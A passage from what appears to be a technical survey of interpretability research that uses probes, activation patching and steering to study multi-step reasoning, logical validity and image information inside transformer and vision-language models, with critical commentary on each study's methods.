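Hou and colleagues name the simplicity of their tasks as a key limitation. No tree is deeper than 2, and those for ProofWriter stop at depth 1, which excludes 30% of that dataset. They left out the deeper problems because the correct tree is often ambiguous. For example, suppose that Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. A model can first conclude that Erin is rough and then that she is white. It can also combine the two rules first, concluding that cold people are white, and then apply this to Erin. Both routes are valid but use the statements in a different order, so the probe is less reliable on deeper problems, where a low height score could mean only that the model took the other route.

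They also acknowledge that averaging over heads hides differences between them. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes such differences in Qwen3-8B on a ProofWriter problem. In some heads, each token attends almost entirely to itself, while in others a run of tokens attends to one earlier token. Averaging blends these patterns, which may be one reason the selection scores for LLaMA were so low.

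The study covers only single-token answers, so it leaves out problems that models can solve only with a chain of thought. Later researchers have traced intermediate steps in other ways. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) describes a small model that finds a path through a tree by moving up the tree one level per layer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trains probes on activations instead of attention weights to predict which steps of a written chain of thought matter for the answer.

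In written chains of thought, attention and logical structure can also differ. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied which sentences most influence what follows. One of its methods blocks attention to a sentence and measures the effect on later ones. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the dependencies found this way with the logical relations in the text, such as which premise supports which conclusion, and found that the two did not match. An annotated tree can therefore describe an argument correctly without accurately showing which steps influence one another inside the model.

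## Unwritten intermediate steps in logic and word problems, from 2024

A model that answers a multi-step problem immediately may have computed the intermediate results in its hidden states, or it may have reached the answer without them. Hou and colleagues looked for these results in attention weights, which show where information comes from but not what the model computes with it. From 2024, other researchers trained small transformers on artificial problems for which they knew every intermediate result, and looked for those results in the hidden states.

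### Finding a path backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to write the path from the root of a tree to a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). Each tree has 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then gives the goal and the root. The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

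Suppose that the edges include 3→8, 3→5, 8→1 and 1→12, the root is 3 and the goal is 12. The model has to choose between 8 and 5 before it has written anything. It finds the answer by backward chaining, which starts at the goal and climbs one edge per layer:

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of 12 in the edge 1→12 now holds both numbers. The head also copies the goal, 12, to the last position.
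2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies its parent, 1.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 1 and copies its parent, 8.
4. The parent of 8 is the root, so the climb is complete and the model writes 8.

With six layers, the model can climb five edges in this way.

Linear probes confirmed the first of these steps. At the child's position, a probe for the whole edge had an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score reached only 0.19, because a token cannot receive information from later tokens. At the positions where the model writes the path, the F1 score of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

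The researchers tested the climb up the tree with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. It replaces an internal value with one from another input for which the hypothesis predicts the same value. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node there should not affect the model's performance. For paths of up to five edges, such swaps preserved almost all of the performance. A probe could have found the right node even if the head's output also contained other information the model needed, but the swaps would then have lowered performance.

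On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. A probe recovered the partial paths after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues derived the probe's labels from the model's attention patterns, so the score mainly confirms that the hidden states contain what the heads attended to. Better evidence comes from patching, where replacing the hidden states at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and a large effect on paths of more than five.

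The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. Probes for the children scored 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The model can therefore do real multi-step deduction, but only to a depth set by its number of layers, and beyond that it relies partly on guesswork. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

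### Which quantities a word problem needs

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on computer-generated word problems, for example about the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. The model writes its solution step by step, which shows the intermediate results but not the plan behind them.

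Suppose a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, skipping E. The model nearly always wrote the shortest solution, even for problems that needed more steps than any in its training data. It must therefore somehow identify which quantities the answer depends on.

To look for this information, the researchers cut off the text after the question and appended the name of one quantity between two special markers. They ran the frozen model on the result and trained a linear classifier to predict, from the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker, whether the quantity was necessary. They also trained a small adjustment to the model's input vectors, so they call the method "nearly linear". The method was 99.6% accurate on problems with 21 operations, the most in training, and 95.5% accurate on problems with 32. It did worse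 on a model with random weights.

Other probes predicted which quantities the model had already computed, their values, and which it could compute next. Another predicted whether one quantity depended on another. It was over 98% accurate even before the question appeared, for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant to it.

Ye and colleagues' method doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the model has identified all the necessary quantities by the end of the question. The quantity's name comes after the problem, and the frozen model processes it through all 12 layers before the classifier receives any input. The model might therefore not compute whether the quantity is necessary until its name appears. The comparison with random weights shows that this ability comes from training, but not that the model uses it before it starts to write.

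The model's mistakes are more informative. It computed unnecessary quantities more often when the researchers replaced a problem's original question with a new one. In their largest problems, it computed 1,566 unnecessary quantities, and the probe wrongly classified 76% of them as necessary, although it was 92% accurate over all quantities. This could happen because the model acts on the information that the probe detects, or because some quantities are hard for any classifier to judge. The researchers did not edit the hidden states to test which explanation is right.

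In a 20-layer model, probes could identify necessary quantities close to the one in the question from early layers, but more distant ones only from deeper layers. When the question came last, a 4-layer model with 1,920 entries per hidden state solved 27% of the 32-operation problems, while a 20-layer model with 576 entries and about half as many parameters solved 87%. These results fit a search that works back from the question over successive layers, as in the tree model.

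### Shortcuts in multi-step arithmetic

A model that writes no intermediate steps has to do all of its reasoning in its hidden states. Lin, Xie and colleagues (*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, 2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to answer chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23 directly. They examined it with activation patching rather than probes.

When the premises always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in training, as well as 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Patching showed that information moved from the end of one step to the end of the next in successive layers. When the researchers changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the result of the second step the same, the effect of patching faded from the third step on, as expected if the model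 passes on only the result.

The model learned a different method when trained on shuffled premises. Accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems, and the order of the premises in the test made little difference. Most errors came from premises that subtract a variable, as in s = 6 − c. Lin and colleagues propose that the model adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them, without computing the intermediate variables.

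A three-step example shows why this often works. Let a = 4 + 14 = 18 and c = a − 12 = 6. The last premise is either s = c + 6, which gives s = 12, or s = 6 − c, which gives s = 0.

| Last premise | Order of premises | Sum of the signed numbers | Shortcut answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = c + 6 | Forward | 4 + 14 − 12 + 6 | 12 | 12 |
| s = c + 6 | Reverse | 6 − 12 + 4 + 14 | 12 | 12 |
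| s = 6 − c | Forward | 4 + 14 − 12 + 6 | 12 | 0 |
| s = 6 − c | Reverse | 6 − 12 + 4 + 14 | 12 | 0 |

Reordering the premises is harmless because a sum is the same in any order. The minus sign before c causes a problem because it reverses the sign of every number that went into c, so the correct sum is 6 − 4 − 14 + 12.

The model's accuracy followed this pattern. On three-step problems without a subtracted variable, it was 100% in both orders. With two subtracted variables, it was 35% in forward order and 15% in reverse. On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, it was at most 5%, about the same as guessing among 23 answers.

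The shortcut does not explain every result. A larger, pre-trained GPT-2 given far more training examples solved 92% of five-step problems with three subtracted variables in forward order and 47% of those with four, which a model that only added up signed numbers could not do.

Large language models from 2024 made similar errors when they had to answer without writing steps. On three-step word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% with no subtracted variable to 28% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 98% to 35%, and to 5% when the premises were in reverse order. Order therefore did matter in the hardest cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models, too, probably rely on shortcuts rather than calculating step by step when they answer directly.

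### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Researchers can also give a model room for intermediate steps without having it write them. CODI trains one network to solve problems both by writing out each step and by producing a few hidden vectors instead before it answers. An additional loss makes the hidden states just before the answer similar in both cases.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used CODI to train a three-layer transformer with six hidden vectors on the calculation

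s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and s₃ is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which is 16 modulo 50. This two-hop problem has one unwritten intermediate result, s₂.

Linear probes could read s₂ almost perfectly from all six hidden vectors. They could not read the last input, x₃, from these vectors, but could read it at the answer position with about 85% accuracy. The model therefore seems to compute s₂ in the hidden vectors, fetch x₃ directly from the prompt, and combine the two at the end.

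To test which copies of s₂ the model uses, Liang and Pan paired problems that had the same x₃ but different values of s₂, then replaced the hidden state at one position with the one from the other problem. The answer changed to match in 90% of cases at the marker just before the vectors, 80% at the first vector and 72% at the second, but in only 0.5% at the fifth and none at the sixth. The last copies of s₂ can be decoded, but changing them one at a time has little or no effect on the answer.

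In another experiment, however, the researchers let the answer position draw on only one of these positions at a time. The model still answered 47% of problems correctly with only the fifth vector and 28% with only the sixth. The late copies appear to be redundant, so replacing one has no effect while the earlier copies remain in place.

In most three-hop runs, probes could decode both intermediate results, with the second appearing near the end of the hidden vectors. With four or more hops, they usually found only the last one or two intermediate results. This was still true at 31 hops, and varying the number of hidden vectors from 1 to 20 made little difference. The model does not store the full chain of results in these vectors, even when there is room for more.

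Liang and Pan trace this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of the information about the earlier steps is lost. A random multiplier from 1 to 49 has a 59% chance of sharing a factor with 50 and so discarding some information. The answer therefore depends mainly on the last few inputs. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier discards information, so every input affects the answer. When the modulus was 41, even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded in long problems.

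Across problems of up to 31 hops, accuracy was 44% for modulus 50 and 9% for modulus 41, while a model of the same size that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both. Accuracy depends more on how much information is lost than on whether the modulus is prime. It was 20% for modulus 49, which is not prime but shares a factor with only one multiplier in eight. The same pattern appeared in a task built from random functions instead of multiplication.

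### Validity and plausibility

Logic problems raise a similar question about whether a model represents that a conclusion follows from its premises, or only that it sounds true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied this in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, using 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism can be valid with a false conclusion, as in "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats", or invalid with a true one, as in "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines".

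When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, its accuracy depended strongly on plausibility:

| | Plausible conclusion (%) | Implausible conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid argument | 67.5 | 98.0 |

Plausibility helped by 39.1 points on valid arguments and hurt by 30.5 points on invalid ones. The average of these differences, called the "content effect", was 0.348, where 0 means that plausibility makes no difference. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096, and in Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

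They looked for validity and plausibility in the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Instead of training a probe, they took the difference between two averages:

v = (average for "valid" answers) − (average for "invalid" answers).

They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from questions about whether a statement was true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either direction reversed almost all the model's answers to the corresponding question. The two directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two Qwen models. The validity direction's similarity to directions for harmlessness and for whether one term is broader than another was between −0.17 and 0.13.

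In some late layers, the plausibility direction also reversed many judgements of validity, and the validity direction reversed judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

This is evidence that the two judgements share a direction that affects the answer, but it may not represent a mixture of the two concepts. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, and the researchers defined the classes by the answers the model was about to give. The two directions could therefore be similar because both partly encode "yes". The comparison tasks do not rule this out, since the model does not accept or reject a claim in either of them. With a chain of thought, the content effect was also much smaller, yet the similarity was about as high as without one.

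Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the two judgements. They subtracted the average hidden state in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's hidden state while it judged syllogisms. At the best layer, this lowered the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 82%.

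*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning often keeps the same bias, with steps that look logical but justify the plausible conclusion.

### What else a logic probe can detect

Valid and invalid syllogisms in that experiment had the same format and vocabulary, but probing experiments on broader kinds of reasoning often lack this control. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems (abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations). The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40, but each kind of problem came from a different dataset, so they could have succeeded by recognising the dataset.

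The researchers then removed everything in the hidden states that a linear regression could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the probes had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because each kind of reasoning had its own dataset. Removing information about the dataset also removed information about the kind of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever the probes had detected. To distinguish reasoning from format, researchers would need to test different kinds of reasoning in the same format.

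Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model along the directions between the three kinds of problem. On their measure of recovered accuracy, these directions scored 40.0% and random ones 31.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant with 20 random directions. The result is therefore not evidence that the model uses these directions to choose how to reason.

Models can accept flawed reasoning when the answer is correct, much as they can when a conclusion is plausible. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions to mathematics problems in which the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, for example because it skipped an essential step. The nine leading models they tested each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the best at detecting flawed solutions, Claude Fable 5, detected only 83.4% of them. GPT-5 detected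 51.6%. In a similar test with easier problems, people solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

Linear probes on four open models found some information about whether reasoning was valid, but the hidden states did not reliably represent these flawed solutions as invalid. Patching in hidden states from a wrong final answer in place of those from the right one often changed both the model's verdict and the probe's output, so the final answer influences how the model represents the reasoning that leads to it.

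## Image information across the layers of multimodal language models, from 2024

The encoders that Salin and colleagues probed process an image and a caption together. Most newer multimodal models instead generate text about an image, one word at a time. Since 2024, researchers probing these models have found that the hidden states often contain visual details that the answers get wrong, but they disagree about where in the model those details stop affecting the answers.

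### From image to next word

The vision encoder in these models cuts the image into small squares and produces a vector for each. The bridge module converts these vectors into image tokens. According to the survey by Lin and colleagues, this module can be as simple as a few feed-forward layers. The image tokens usually come before the words of the question, and the language model processes the whole sequence to predict the next word. Most researchers probe the last token because it can draw on both the image and the question.

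### Matching captions to images

*Probing Multimodal Large Language Models for Global and Local Semantic Representations* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines which layers represent an image as a whole. The probe had to predict whether a caption belonged to an image. The images and captions came from MS COCO, a collection of more than 200,000 labelled photographs, each with five human-written captions.

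For each correct caption, the researchers sampled 5,000 captions of other images and used the one closest in meaning as the wrong caption. A random caption would be too easy to reject, since a single object in a photograph of a kitchen can be enough to rule out a caption about surfing. They gave the model the image, then the words "This image describes", the caption, and "Is it right? Answer:". At each layer, they trained a two-class linear probe on the last token's hidden state.

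In all four models tested, accuracy peaked below the top layer and then declined. The best layer was the 9th of 24 in Kosmos-2, the 23rd in LaVIT, the 20th in Emu and the 18th in Qwen-VL.

Some of the "wrong" captions probably fit their images, because many photographs show the same kind of scene, such as a man riding a wave. Such errors would lower accuracy at every layer, so they are unlikely to explain the decline. Captions with general wording may also be chosen as the wrong caption more often than others, which would let a probe do better than chance without the image. Testing the probe on mismatched pairs, like those in Salin and colleagues' study, would measure this effect.

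### Naming the missing object

In a second task, probes predicted whether an image contained each of 80 kinds of object. Tao and colleagues used two prompts. One ended after "This image contains the following types of objects:", and the other went on to list every kind of object in the image except the one being probed. If an image shows a person, a dog and a frisbee, the prompt for the "person" probe lists only the dog and the frisbee, so a good model should name the person next.

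The list improved the probes' performance in the upper layers of all four models but reduced it in the lowest layers. Tao and colleagues conclude that upper layers concentrate on the word the model is about to write. Three other wordings of the prompt gave similar results in Kosmos-2.

The list also gives clues about what else is in the photograph. A photograph with a surfboard or a tennis racket probably shows a person, so a probe could perform better with the list even if the image tokens came from another photograph.

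The researchers recorded Kosmos-2's next token for 10,000 images, 5,409 of which showed people. The table gives the five most frequent tokens after each prompt.

| No objects listed, people in image | No objects listed, no people | Other objects listed, people in image | Other objects listed, no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (96.6%) | A (95.3%) | man (10.6%) | and (12.5%) |
| a (0.8%) | a (1.3%) | people (10.2%) | grass (4.2%) |
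| black (0.6%) | zebra (1.0%) | woman (6.4%) | building (2.8%) |
| two (0.4%) | Gir (0.6%) | and (5.1%) | street (2.8%) |
| tennis (0.2%) | two (0.4%) | tennis (4.3%) | mirror (2.3%) |

When the other objects were listed, five of the ten most frequent tokens for images with people were words for people, and these five made up 32% of the tokens. None of the ten most frequent tokens for images without people was a word for a person. Without the list, the model nearly always began with "A", whether or not the image showed a person.

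### Do the top layers lose the image?

Tao and colleagues suggest that the top layers lose information about the whole image because training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Their results support this better for the last layer than for the upper layers in general. In the object task, the probes improved up to the second-to-last layer and then became much worse. In Kosmos-2, the caption probes had been getting worse since layer 9, so over the same layers the hidden states became more informative about which objects an image contains and less informative about whether a caption fits.

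The caption result also needs an extra assumption, because the next word after "Is it right? Answer:" should be the answer, which is what the probe predicts. A model that could do the task would need this information in its top layer. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models often fail at such tasks because they haven't been fine-tuned for them. If so, the decline should be smaller for pairs that the model judges correctly, which would be easy to check.

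A rival explanation is that the information remains in the model, either at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't read. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that the tokens of the user's request store information about the whole image. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that vectors computed from the image tokens inside the language model can still be used to separate objects from their background.

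In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced this movement by swapping some of a model's hidden states between two runs. Both runs asked the same question about left and right, but one used a photograph and the other its mirror image. Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while swapping the text tokens mattered more in later layers. In a narrow band of middle layers, swapping only the tokens for the objects named in the question was enough. An object's location had therefore passed from the image tokens to the tokens for the object's name, which a probe on the last token does not cover.

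Another intervention supports part of Tao and colleagues' explanation. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of one of three squares in a row. Suppose the question is about the first square, which is red, and the third square is blue. They patched in the last token's hidden state from a run on another image, where the question was about the third square, which was black. When they patched at layers up to 19, the model still answered "red". At layers 20 to 22 it answered "blue", so the patched state carried the position of the square. From layer 23 on it answered "black", so the state carried the answer itself.

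*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar shift when models miscount. It used images in which something familiar has an unusual number of parts, such as an animal with an extra leg, and trained a separate probe, with its own hidden layer, on each layer of the model. When a Qwen model answered with the usual number instead of the true one, the probe for at least one middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. At later layers, the probes gave the usual number a higher probability. The last token's hidden state therefore comes to reflect the answer the model is about to give, even when that answer conflicts with the image.

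Tao and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so they could not test whether the models used the information the probes decoded. Their tasks also involved no mathematics or logic.

### Dog breeds under different questions

*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) divided the layers into finer stages. Yu and Lee gave LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs and asked, "Does this image show an animal?" At each of the 32 layers, they trained a linear probe on the last token to predict the breed. They then changed the question without retraining the probes.

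Changing one verb from "show" to "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, but accuracy recovered in deeper layers. When the model had to answer "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no", accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee infer that layers 1 to 4 process the image, layers 5 to 11 connect it with the wording, layers 12 to 15 determine the answer, and later layers format it. Qwen2-VL had the same stages but used fewer layers for the first and more for determining the answer.

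The answer's form has its influence in late layers, which agrees with Tao and colleagues' account. But a probe trained with one question can fail with another because the model now encodes the breed along different directions, as happened with the word maps when Matsutani and colleagues added examples to a prompt. Training new probes with the new question would show whether the breed is still decodable. The model also doesn't need the breed to tell whether the image shows an animal, so a lower score doesn't mean that it has lost information it needs.

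### Answers worse than the visual features allow

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with information read directly from their vision encoders. Most of the readouts did not use trained probes. For example, to find which of four marked points in one image matches a point in another, the researchers chose the one with the most similar vector. The table gives accuracy for a model built on DINOv2, an encoder trained without text.

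| Task | Encoder readout (%) | Model's answer (%) | Answer with blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match a point across two views | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match an art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the image with a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

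On most of these tasks, the model did little or no better with the image than without it. The encoder readouts generally worked just as well on the image tokens inside the language model, apart from some sharp drops in its last layer. Those drops can't have harmed the answers, because no later layer uses the image tokens. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the bridge and the language model separately, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. This is good evidence that performance was limited mainly by how the language model used the visual features.

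The readout's task is easier than the model's, however, because the researchers specify which points to compare and how, while the model has to find the marked points, compare them and name the right letter. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) separates some of these steps with a task in which the model must find an exact copy of a squiggle. Comparing the image features directly gave 100% accuracy. A probe at the position where Qwen3-VL-8B gives its answer reached 64%, and the model was right 41% of the time. Accuracy therefore fell by 36 percentage points before the answer position, at least as measured by this probe, and by another 23 between there and the answer.

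*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models convert what an image shows into words and so ignore details that have no name, which may explain part of the difficulty. In *Seen but Unsaid*, both the probe and the model were more accurate on shapes with familiar names, but the gap between them stayed almost the same. Names therefore seem to help the information reach the answer position, but not to help the model use it there.

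A gap between a probe's results and a model's answers can also depend heavily on how the researcher asks the question, including the form the answer must take. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026), Qwen3-VL-4B had to choose an object's location from nine options. It was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates.

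Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) used linear probes throughout *Response Wide Shut?*, with shuffled labels as a control. They probed the average of the vectors at each of three points in each model. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Vision encoder (%) | After the bridge (%) | Language model output (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
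| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Number of objects, 1 to 4 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relation | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The largest loss was for dog breeds, and it occurred inside the language model. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concerned dog breeds, and Chandhok and colleagues suggest that it had too little training in connecting these visual features with words. In the related model LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, still far below the encoder's 91.0%.

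*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that linear probes on six models' vision encoders detected changes to an image with 72% to 79% accuracy, even though the models' answers rarely changed. The 83 examples were selected because one of the models had responded little to image changes, which makes the gap look larger than it would on ordinary examples. An answer also shouldn't change if the altered detail is irrelevant to the question.

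The language model can also make up for weak visual features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked some of the attention in three models' vision encoders, so each part of the image was encoded with less information from the parts around it. The language models largely recovered the lost performance.

### Spatial relations and surfaces

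The pattern in Chandhok and colleagues' results reverses for spatial relations, where the model's answers were more accurate than the encoder probe. They conclude that the encoder loses information about how objects are arranged. But the encoder never receives the question, and the correct answer may depend on it. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the answer is "left" for the dog and "right" for the cat. A probe that can tell side-by-side arrangements from vertical ones, but doesn't know which object the question is about, would be right 50% of the time. Across all the models, the encoder probes scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. The low scores may therefore be due to the design of the task rather than a weakness of the encoder.

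Cui and colleagues found much clearer spatial information by probing individual image tokens. They used images of three objects in a row or column. They trained linear probes on the tokens covering the objects, taken immediately after the bridge, to predict whether each object came first, second or third. Trained on only 90 images, the probes were almost perfectly accurate on 30 new ones.

The same probes also gave consistent predictions for the background. They gave tokens above and below an object the same label as the object, forming strips across the image. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder spreads information about the layout over the whole image. But the objects in their artificial images always stood in the same places, so a probe could succeed, and produce the same strips, from each token's position alone. The probes also did well on a harder test, using photographs in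 which the objects varied in size and position.

Amplifying the encoder's spatial information in all the image tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about ordinary COCO photographs, which is better evidence that the models use this information.

Kang and colleagues steered the words instead. They placed objects at each point of a 4-by-4 grid and recorded the hidden state of the object's name in a question. To isolate location, they subtracted the object's average over the grid:

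location vector = hidden state at this location − average hidden state over all locations.

The researchers then averaged these vectors over many objects. Across 11 models, adding the vector for one side of the image and subtracting the vector for the other reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%. The vectors were scaled to five times the length of the hidden state, so the test shows that these directions can change an answer but does not measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

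The two studies differ in emphasis. Kang and colleagues place the reasoning in the text tokens, while Cui and colleagues consider the vision encoder the main source of spatial information and the language model's additions secondary. Both can be right if the encoder supplies the layout and the language model's middle layers transfer it to the question's tokens.

Probes can also recover the geometry of a surface. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) studied images of textured surfaces that slant away from the viewer. Linear probes on the averaged image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted the slant relative to the line of sight with an R² of 0.988, although the model's own judgments of slant were poor. Linear probes also identified the direction in which a surface curved with 96% accuracy.

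Probes could decode the slant almost perfectly after the encoder's first transformer layer, whereas R² was 0.031 before it. One layer of a wide network may make such a simple property readable even with random weights, as Kutluozen and colleagues found for position. Probing an untrained copy of the encoder would show how much of this result depends on training.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

Training on images may also affect how a model reasons when it receives no image. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probes with erasure on text-only problems. In one task, the model follows directions and decides whether they lead back to the start. In the control task, it evaluates logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and" and "or".

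Chameleon-7B represents images as tokens from the same vocabulary as words. Researchers subtracted the average vector of its image tokens from the average vector of its text tokens and erased the resulting direction from the hidden states. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on logic problems by 5.6 points. Erasing it at layer 20 had no such effect. In LLaMA-7B, a comparable model not trained on images, erasing the same direction lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points.

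Probes then classified problems as navigation or logic. A probe on the full hidden state was 100% accurate at every layer, probably because the two tasks use different words, so its accuracy could not indicate where erasure would matter. A probe on the chosen direction alone also reached 100% at layer 5, where erasure did the most damage. But probes on random directions were nearly as accurate at that layer, so the overlap between peak accuracy and peak damage is weak evidence that a probe can locate the layers where erasure matters.

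In BAGEL, being able to decode information along a direction did not mean that the model used that direction. The model has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, both connected to the same language model. The researchers computed a direction for each pathway. Along the understanding direction, the probe was most accurate at layers 25 to 27, at 70% to 74%, but erasing that direction across the last layers did not selectively harm navigation. Erasing the generation direction from the same layers reduced navigation performance by 16.8 points more than logic performance.

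The low accuracies make these effects harder to interpret. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%, yet Chameleon scored 42% on navigation before the erasure and 14% after it. If the erasure had removed only information about directions, the model should still have been right about half the time, so much of the drop must come from replies that were unusable or systematically wrong.

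The same problem affects the study's example of unused information. A probe on Emu3 predicted whether a route ended ahead of or behind its start with 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. The model answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation problems correctly, again far below guessing. The probe's best layer was also the embedding layer, where the last token's vector should not contain anything about the rest of the prompt. The 90% accuracy is weak evidence that Emu3 had computed where the route ended.

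The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is more convincing because the model's accuracy was high to begin with. On problems about coloured objects, erasing the direction at layer 8 alone lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 6.5%, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 2.0 points. Yet a probe on this direction distinguished navigation from logic problems only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

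## Predicting whether a written solution will be correct, from 2025

Most of the probes described so far predict a fact about the input, such as the owner of an Othello disc or the breed of a dog. Since 2025, researchers have also trained probes to predict whether a model's own solution to a problem will be correct, which extends the work on arithmetic errors from single sums to long chains of thought. Each label describes one attempt by one model, so two attempts at the same problem can have different labels. Anything correlated with success, such as the problem being easy, can improve the probe's accuracy.

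Kadavath and colleagues trained language models in 2022 to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states in 2023 to detect false statements.

### Intermediate answers and first tokens

Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they often reach an answer, check it and then try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split such chains at words like "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model judge the answer in each part. They trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. The probe could have a hidden layer, but a linear probe often did best in their search over settings.

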